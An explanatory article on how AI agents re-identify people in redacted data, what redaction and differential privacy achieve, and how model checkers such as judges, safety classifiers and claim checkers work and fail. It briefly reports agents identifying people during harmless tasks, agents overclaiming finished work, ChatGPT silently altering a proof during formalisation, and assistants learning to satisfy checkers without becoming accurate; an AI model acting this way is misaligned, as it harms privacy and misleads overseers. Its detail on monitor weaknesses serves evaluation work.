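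An AI agent can re-identify people even when nobody is trying to. In a controlled test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 linked anonymised records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the task was harmless and didn't ask for an identity. A company that uses an agent to analyse redacted customer chats could therefore end up with names it never asked for. Ko and colleagues also repeated an earlier attack on film ratings released by Netflix. Given two slightly altered ratings per person and 1,000 candidates, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The algorithm designed for the original attack found it 56.0–60.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, so the gain depends on the model.

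### Better redaction and what it costs

Agents can also help prevent re-identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system in which a model with web search first lists the details in an interview that might identify the speaker. AURA then masks the passages that reveal those details, writes several sets of replacements, and chooses the set that leaks the least identifying information. In effect, it tries to work out for each document the exact list that the iterative anonymiser needed in RAT-Bench.

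The researchers tested it on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, all of which an agent had matched to a person or a small group. Each range below covers three attacking agents.

| Treatment | Re-identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
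| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 69–76% |

AURA gave better protection than the iterative anonymiser and kept slightly more of the content. Two of the attacking models were not used in any version of AURA, so this is stronger evidence than a test against the anonymiser's own model. But published interviews remain available, and these results can't show what a better agent will find in them in two years.

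The trade-off was worse on other material. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested redaction on 514 student essays, corporate emails and government emails, with written policies defining what was sensitive. The most protective method hid 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the other facts.

A tool can also remove most of the listed words and still leave most of the information. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Azure's commercial tool failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. This is consistent with Azure's 95% recall on hospital records, because that test counted identifying words, whereas Xin and colleagues counted what someone could still infer with the help of other harmless-looking facts.

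### What stays in training data

Developers of large language models usually apply much lighter filters than any of these, because they have so much text to process. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, reports using pattern matching to find email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers across hundreds of terabytes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text that was filtered in the same way for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Filters like these leave names, home addresses and life stories in the text.

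Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. In a 0.1% sample, they found credit card and passport numbers, and they estimated that the full set includes at least 136,000 images of people's CVs. The curators had used software to blur faces, and in their own tests it detected about 90.5% of them. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, over 2.2 million times, so a later correction won't reach every copy. The audit covers images and captions and doesn't measure how much personal data text filters miss.

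Personal data in a training set is a bigger problem if the model can repeat it. Researchers have extracted memorised training text from ChatGPT, including personal data. But Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many tests count guesses as memorisation. A model that sees the name Grace Bell and a company's web address can guess that her email address starts with grace.bell@ without having seen it before.

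To separate the two, Luo and colleagues measured the overlap between each prompt and its target, which is the length of the longest run of characters they share divided by the length of the target. They gave models the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The overlap averaged 90% for the email addresses that the model got right and 50% for those it got wrong. For prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

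This is good evidence that some older tests exaggerated the problem, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. Wen and Li's results also suggest that the risk is real for people with a public profile. With web search switched off, three recent open models still named 15–28% of the people in the synthetic interviews. A model that rarely reproduces private phone numbers may still have learned enough about someone to identify them from a description.

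### Anonymous and pseudonymous data in law

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to data only if someone can still identify the person it describes. A company can therefore keep, share or train on anonymous data without following the GDPR's rules. Pseudonymous data no longer names people, but someone could link it back to them with additional information, so it is still personal data and the rules apply.

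If the support company replaces "Grace Bell" with PERSON-1 and keeps the list of names, its chats are pseudonymous. Destroying the list doesn't necessarily make them anonymous, because they may still contain a phrase like "the only vet in Ludlow". The GDPR's test is whether someone is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A collection that was anonymous when identification took an investigator several days may no longer be anonymous, even with its text unchanged, when an agent can do it in four minutes for $0.50.

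The GDPR sets no percentage for "reasonably likely". In Britain, as Krčo and colleagues explain, the standard for health data requires that an attacker can't narrow the candidates to fewer than five people, and the regulator has recently asked organisations to consider attackers who use language models. A tool's recall doesn't show whether the redacted text meets that standard or would withstand such attackers.

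### Differential privacy and synthetic data

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on finding identifiers. It applies to a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. Procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

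So including Grace Bell's messages can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. When ε is 10, it is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or can look up, and it will also hold against future models.

To train a model this way, developers limit how much any one example can change it and add random noise. This usually makes the model perform worse. The guarantee also covers only what the developers define as one person's data. If they define it as a single message, a customer who wrote 50 messages gets much weaker protection, as does someone mentioned in many other customers' messages.

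Rewriting individual texts with differential privacy has worked badly so far. Li and colleagues tested DP-MLM, which replaces words at random under a separate ε for each token. At ε = 10 the agents identified nobody, but only because the rewriting made the interviews useless, keeping none of their research content. At ε = 140 the interviews kept 59.3% of it, and the agents identified between four and ten of the 53 people. AURA kept more of the content and protected privacy about as well or better, though it has no formal guarantee. DP-MLM's guarantee is weak because the ε values add up. By the simplest calculation, an interview of 1,000 tokens at ε = 10 has a total ε of 10,000.

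Synthetic data consists of new records that a model generates to resemble the originals. It doesn't guarantee privacy on its own, since the model may copy a rare detail from a real record. In an extreme example, a model wrote every word of Wen and Li's interviews using facts about real people, and agents could name about half of those people. If developers train the generating model with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers everything the model writes. This training requires many documents, and the noise it adds tends to remove unusual cases, which may be the ones an analyst most wants to see.

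| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction or rewriting | Nothing formal | Leaves indirect identifiers, or removes useful content |
| Synthetic data alone | Nothing formal | May copy real details or invent false ones |
| Training with differential privacy, including for synthetic data | A limit on the influence of one person's data | Lower quality; needs many documents |
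| Rewriting one text with differential privacy | A limit for each token, weak for a whole text | Destroys most of the content at strict settings |

Differential privacy could make sense for the support company when it trains a model on thousands of old chats. It can't help an employee find out why the company charged Grace Bell twice, because the employee needs her actual message. The company still depends on redaction for stored chats, and it should treat the redacted text as personal data unless it can show that nobody is reasonably likely to identify the customers.

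## How does one model check another model's output?

A checker's job is to help the next customer get a correct answer, since redaction only protects the customers in the company's stored chats.

Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a kettle and when they would get their money back. The company's refund policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, with a full refund to the original payment method. It contains nothing about how long refunds take. The order record shows that the customer paid £40 by card and that the kettle arrived on 1 March. The assistant replies, "You can return the kettle until 31 March. We'll refund the full £40 to your card, and the money will arrive within five working days."

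The assistant had no basis for promising five working days. The promise might happen to be true, which makes the lack of basis harder to spot. Operators commonly use five designs to check answers like this one.

| Design | What it receives | What it returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge | A question, one or two answers, and written criteria | A score, or the better answer | Comparing models or prompts before release |
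| Safety classifier | A user's message, an answer, or both | A label or probability for each kind of harm | Screening live traffic |
| Claim checker | An answer and source documents | A verdict on each claim | Answers and reports based on documents |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers to one question | A measure of how far their meanings differ | Spotting guesses when there is no source to consult |
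| Code or calculation reviewer | The work, its surroundings and tools to run it | Comments on specific faults | Changes to software |

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric judge is a general language model with marking instructions. The operator writes the criteria, software adds the question and the answer, and the judge returns a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a paper on safety in languages with little training data, uses GPT-4o-mini as a rubric judge that returns 1 if an answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Much of the prompt covers borderline cases. For example, an answer that contains a refusal but still supplies something useful gets a 0.

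Rubrics can also measure how fully an answer meets a set of criteria. To test Anthropic's safeguards, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a separate rubric for each dangerous question and used several model calls to count how many criteria an answer met. It treated an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

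A judge can instead choose between two answers. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so careful testers ask twice with the order swapped.

If the judge is given only the kettle question and the reply, with criteria such as clarity and completeness, it will probably give the reply a high score. The five-day promise may raise the score, because it answers the second half of the question. In a comparison, the reply could beat an accurate one stating that the policy gives no timescale. The judge has a reasonable chance of detecting that the promise is unsupported only if the operator also supplies the policy and tells the judge to penalise unsupported statements.

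The method became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. According to Brodsky's *Who watches the AI watchers?*, Meta's later Self-Taught Evaluator, which learned from AI-generated examples, agreed with human judgments 88.7% of the time on the RewardBench test. But people who hadn't read the refund policy might also prefer the five-day reply, so a judge could agree with them perfectly and still be wrong.

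A judge model usually adds one model call per answer. If the rubric, question and answer total 1,000 tokens and the model costs $1 per million input tokens, a million checks cost about $1,000, plus a small amount for generating the verdicts.

### Classifying for safety

Developers train a safety classifier to recognise particular kinds of harm. It is usually smaller than the assistant and returns only a few labels, so it can work quickly enough for live chat. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier with eight billion parameters achieved an average F1 of 84.9% across the tasks of recognising harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Each decision took 57 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first, took roughly 13 to 16 times as long.

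Anthropic's system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows how operators can reduce the cost. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. This cost about 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, which reads everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. If the cheap classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap one passes on a share *p*, the average cost is

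*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute use was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the second classifier on all traffic would use. False alarms from the first classifier only waste some compute, since the second makes the final decision.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. An assistant already calculates a large set of internal numbers for every token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm, which takes almost no extra computing. The whole system needed one-fortieth of the computing used by the single, computation-heavy classifier. An earlier Anthropic system had increased computing by 23%. If that figure is a fair baseline, the new system adds about 1%.

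In a trial, the final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. At those rates, the support company would have about 500 flagged conversations a month instead of 3,800. These figures include both correct and mistaken flags, so they are only an upper limit on false alarms, and they don't measure recall.

The kettle reply would pass any of these classifiers, because it contains nothing dangerous. The company could train its own classifier to flag promises about money, but the classifier would need the policy and the order record to distinguish the correct promise of £40 from the unsupported promise of five days.

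### Checking each claim against a source

A claim checker is the natural choice for the kettle reply. It works in three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "The money" becomes "the refund for the kettle".
2. Search software finds the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. A model decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

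| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle until 31 March | 30-day limit in the policy; delivery on 1 March | Supported |
| The company will refund £40 to the customer's card | Full refund to the original payment method; £40 paid by card | Supported |
| The refund will arrive within five working days | None | Unsupported |

The result depends heavily on whether the source document is accurate. If the company cut the return period to 14 days last week but didn't update the document, the checker will approve an answer that gives the old period. The checker also examines only what the answer contains. If the policy makes customers pay for return postage and the answer omits this, the checker won't flag the omission, although a rubric judge with the policy and a criterion for completeness might.

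Some products assign the steps to different models. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026) describes Vera, a Dutch service in which Claude writes an answer, GPT checks the facts, Grok looks for weak arguments and Perplexity searches the web for sources. IO+ gives no figures for accuracy, delay or cost, but four models in sequence will normally be slower and more expensive than one. Web search could also make the kettle check worse, because many shops promise refunds within five working days and a page from one of them might seem to support the claim.

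There is better evidence on SAFE, an older claim checker that looks up each claim on Google. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, found that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When they re-examined 100 of the disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 and wrong in 24, so human labels can be a poor ground truth for this kind of work. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

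### Measuring agreement between samples

If there is no source to check against, software can ask the assistant the same question several times. An assistant that is guessing will often give different answers. Another model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. "Five working days" and "one working week" would go in the same group.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used a standard measure of uncertainty for this. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is

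*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose that, of ten replies about the kettle, two give a refund deadline of two working days, four give five, three give ten and one gives a month. The entropy for the refund deadline is then 1.28. If all ten give the same return date, the entropy for that claim is zero. The software would flag the refund deadline but not the return date.

But the assistant may promise five working days in all ten replies, perhaps because that phrase appeared on many shopping sites in its training data. The entropy is then zero for this claim as well, and the promise passes the check. The method detects answers that vary, so it misses any error the model makes every time.

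Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen incorrect answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 79% of the time. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Checking all 45 pairs of samples in both directions would take 90 short comparisons, though software can reduce this number by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. Generating the samples at the same time reduces the delay but not the computation.

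### Reviewing code and calculations

A model that reviews code can also run the program and search the rest of the code for anything the change might break. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding system. With these abilities, a model found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

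OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In its formula, the value of posting a comment is

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a programmer takes five minutes to check a model's comment on some code, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If fixing the fault early would save an hour, the comment is worth posting when it is more than about 21% likely to be correct. If fixing it early would save only ten minutes, the comment must be more than 75% likely to be correct. The model should therefore report a possible security hole even when it is unsure, but report a spelling mistake only when it is fairly confident.

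Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of precision, since programmers sometimes ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

Anthropic's reviewer is slower and more thorough. Several agents look for different kinds of fault, and a further step tests their findings against how the code behaves. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25, and engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The 1% figure comes from the company selling the product, and it leaves out faults the reviewer missed and wrong findings that nobody marked. The price may be reasonable for an important software change, but reviewing a million support conversations a month this way would cost at least $15 million.

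A similar reviewer could recalculate the kettle's return date and would catch the mistake if the assistant had written 13 March, but it couldn't check the five-day promise this way because there is nothing to calculate.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Code partly shares this advantage, because a reviewer can show that a change is wrong with one input that makes it fail, while the programmer must get every part right.

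Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch a large share of known serious faults while using a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. The test contained only faults that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't measure how well the reviewer finds faults that people overlook. With less computing available, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, which matters because AI-written code most needs checks that use little computing.

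The advantage disappears when the checker lacks a necessary fact. If neither the assistant nor the checker has information on how long the company takes to pay refunds, more reasoning won't supply it. At best, the checker can detect that the information is missing. A weak model with access to the payment records would be a better checker here than a strong model without it.

Even proofs can be hard to check when they are long and written in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to establish that a research-level proof is correct without expert review. AI has widened the gap between the time it takes to produce a proof and the time it takes to check one. Results in OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Experts can take years to review a long technical paper, Monash University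 mathematician Melissa Lee notes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

Having a model check a proof doesn't necessarily settle whether the proof is correct. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Without an expert or a more reliable check, a reader can't tell whether the proof or the model's assessment is wrong.

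### Exact checks and OpenAI's mathematics release

An exact check follows fixed rules, so it gives the same result every time. It can be useless on a wider question even when it is completely reliable on a narrow one.

| Exact check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test, which runs code on a chosen input | The code returns 31 March for a delivery on 1 March | Whether it handles other dates, such as those in leap years |
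| Database look-up | The order record contains a price of £40 | Whether the record is right |
| Proof assistant, which checks a formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |

Lean is a proof assistant and the programming language in which people or models write proofs for it to check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so an unreliable model can produce a thousand failed attempts and one valid proof, and Lean will reject the failures.

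On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems.

Counts of the Lean proofs differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Lee reported the same week that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the repository's figure as about 42%. Since 300 is about 42% of 722, the higher figures probably count manuscripts instead of problems. On any of these counts, more than half had no Lean proof.

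OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

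Lean's approval also does not show that the written proof is correct, because a model usually translates the proof into Lean and can change the argument on the way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

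Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers therefore have good reason to believe the theorem, but they still need to check the paper's own argument.

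Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is well written. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

The kettle reply has the same translation problem on a smaller scale. A database can show that a particular kettle arrived on 1 March, but if the customer ordered two, a model may have looked up the wrong one.

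### What happens after the verdict

An operator can do four things with a checked answer:

- Pass it to the customer.
- Block it and show a standard message instead.
- Retry, by giving the assistant the objection and asking for a new answer.
- Send it to a person.

A retry makes the most sense for the kettle reply because the assistant can remove the five-day promise and keep the two correct statements, whereas blocking would discard a mostly useful answer. The software should also check the new version, but an assistant that retries repeatedly may learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate.

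Retries can also save a lot of staff time. If a checker flags 3% of the company's million monthly answers and a person spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month. If one retry resolves 80% of the flagged answers, reviewing the rest takes 200 hours.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier that returns a verdict, the type of harm and a confidence score, which software can use to choose a response. An operator could automatically block a request that the classifier labels as cyber-abuse with high confidence, and send a less certain case about regulated advice to a larger classifier or a person. Code review tools tend to be more cautious. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* says the tool's reviews neither approve nor block a change, so programmers still decide.

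Timing limits how a company can check answers in a live chat. Anthropic's classifier examines an answer in small batches as the assistant writes it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. A claim checker needs at least a complete claim and time to search, so the company must either make the customer wait or risk correcting the five-day promise after the customer has read it.

The company also needs a rule for when the checker crashes or returns something unreadable. Letting every answer through leaves customers unprotected until someone fixes the fault, while blocking every answer stops the support service from working. Letting answers through is probably better for questions about kettles, but a service that advises on medical doses should block them.

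## How often are model checkers wrong, and can their errors be corrected for?

A checker can agree with people on most answers and still miss most faults, because clear and correct answers usually outnumber faulty ones. Yet developers often support a checker by citing only its overall rate of agreement with people, such as the 80% that made rubric judges popular.

### High agreement, few faults found

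In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. The invalid feedback included wrong fixes and references to code that the student hadn't written.

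Studies of this kind usually measure recall on correct answers instead of on faults. Recall here is therefore the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Most of the 14 checkers had a recall above 96% but a specificity below 25%. With exactly those rates, 1,000 pieces of feedback would divide like this:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
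|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 888 | 56 | 944 |
| Rejected | 37 | 19 | 56 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The checker agrees with the experts 90.7% of the time, while software that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the university's research team, describes the checkers as essentially rubber-stamping.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%. Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could do much better without also rejecting a lot of valid feedback, since all 14 models missed the same 26% of invalid items.

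These models date from 2025 or earlier and the study covers one task, so a current model checking refund answers could do much better. The company would have to measure that model's specificity to find out.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that is harder to inflate. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then

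κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Software that accepts everything scores 0, and the checker in the table scores about 0.24.

A checker with high overall agreement can also rank models wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a checker with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 percentage points. In the worst case, it overstates one model's score and understates another's, which can reverse a true difference of almost 30 points. They also found distortions in practice. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but using its answers as the marking key badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models.

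### Consistent checkers can still be wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 checkers from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two answers, the checkers' raw agreement with those choices ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51.

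Correcting for chance can't explain that whole gap. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people called ties from raw agreement but apparently include them in kappa, so much of the gap probably comes from checkers picking a winner where people saw a tie.

Checkers differed much more on JudgeBench, which tests whether they pick the objectively correct answer. The last column below shows position bias on MT-Bench. Each pair of answers is shown in both orders, and position bias is how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer is from 50%.

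| Checker | Agreement on JudgeBench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 0.58 | 12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 | 4.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.29 | 19.2 points |

The best 2026 models are clearly better than GPT-4o at choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.4 and some others might score higher in normal use, because Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. But choosing between two answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer contains a fault, so a score of 96% doesn't rule out the low specificity that Jain and colleagues found.

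Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), but it had the worst position bias of all 21 checkers. High repeatability doesn't make a checker useful, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Results on one benchmark also didn't carry over well to another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench.

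### Asking the same checker again

Low repeatability is still a problem, because a verdict that changes on a second run can't be right both times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times for each task. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that task, but the figure was about 3% on 14 of the tasks and about 24% on the other 15. For one reasoning task, the most common verdict appeared only 44% of the time.

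This test was hard by design because both answers in each pair were good. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes may come from position bias. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output, cut the rates to 2.8% and 7.9% for the two models. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

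Newer checkers aren't perfectly repeatable either:

- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 comparisons at temperature zero. The verdict was the same every time for 80% of them.
- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted to leaving a review unfinished. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of 774 cases.

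Averages are much steadier than single verdicts because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an unchanged test on the Arena-Hard benchmark moved the total score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. A developer comparing two models may therefore see a stable result even though the same kind of checker is less predictable when it judges a single customer's answer.

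A majority vote over repeated runs reduces this noise. Yagubyan found that the vote needed 11 runs, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. On the less stable tasks, even 50 runs weren't enough. Repeating the check, like comparing several answers from the assistant, misses any mistake that is the same every time.

### Order, length and specialist subjects

Position bias occurs even when models judge very short texts. Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four language models compare dictionary definitions, some from established dictionaries and some written by the models. The models chose the definition shown first in 65.7% of 8,000 comparisons. They also tended to favour their own definitions, and they agreed with each other only modestly (kappa of 0.36).

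Asking a checker to compare two answers twice, with their order swapped, doubles the cost. Counting contradictory verdicts as ties cancels the order bias in the average, but the developer still can't tell which of the tied answers was better. Contradictory verdicts are more common when the material is hard. Among the 16 checkers that Norman and colleagues tested for this, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

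The length of an answer seems to affect checkers' verdicts less than it used to. Studies from around 2023 found that checkers often preferred longer answers. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 checkers. They used only one set of instructions, though, and warn that the result may not hold for others. Checkers could also prefer longer answers and still show a near-zero correlation if those answers happened to be slightly worse. The support company could test for this by adding harmless padding to some answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

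In specialist subjects, a checker can be consistent without knowing the subject well:

- **Law.** *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models re-mark answers from Thai bar exams at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost exactly the same marks each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied more.
- **Chemistry.** *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a checker that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs, about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. An operator could send those borderline cases to a person.
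- **Education.** In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), the checker in use changed its pass-or-fail verdict on 2.6–6.6% of repeated test questions, depending on their format. A second checker, Qwen3-235B, caught only 8.3% of the questions that the first had failed. Since the comparison is with another model, this shows that at least one of them is unreliable but doesn't show which.

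*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes, more favourably, that well-prompted checkers agree with people on subjective tasks at least as much as people agree with each other. This is compatible with the Singapore results, because people's preferences can determine which of two poems is better liked but not whether advice on a faulty program is correct.

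### Correcting a measured pass rate

A developer who knows a checker's recall and specificity can correct the pass rate it reports. Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. The checker accepts a share *r* of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *s* of the incorrect ones. The pass rate it reports is therefore

*p* = *rθ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *θ*)

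Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *p* = (*r* + *s* − 1)*θ* + (1 − *s*), and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

Medical researchers have long used the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the support company's checker has a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, and 60% of the assistant's answers are correct. The checker marks 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 87.6%, of the answers as correct. Putting 0.876 into the formula gives 0.126 / 0.21, which recovers the true 60%.

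| True pass rate | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 40% | 83.4% |
| 60% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

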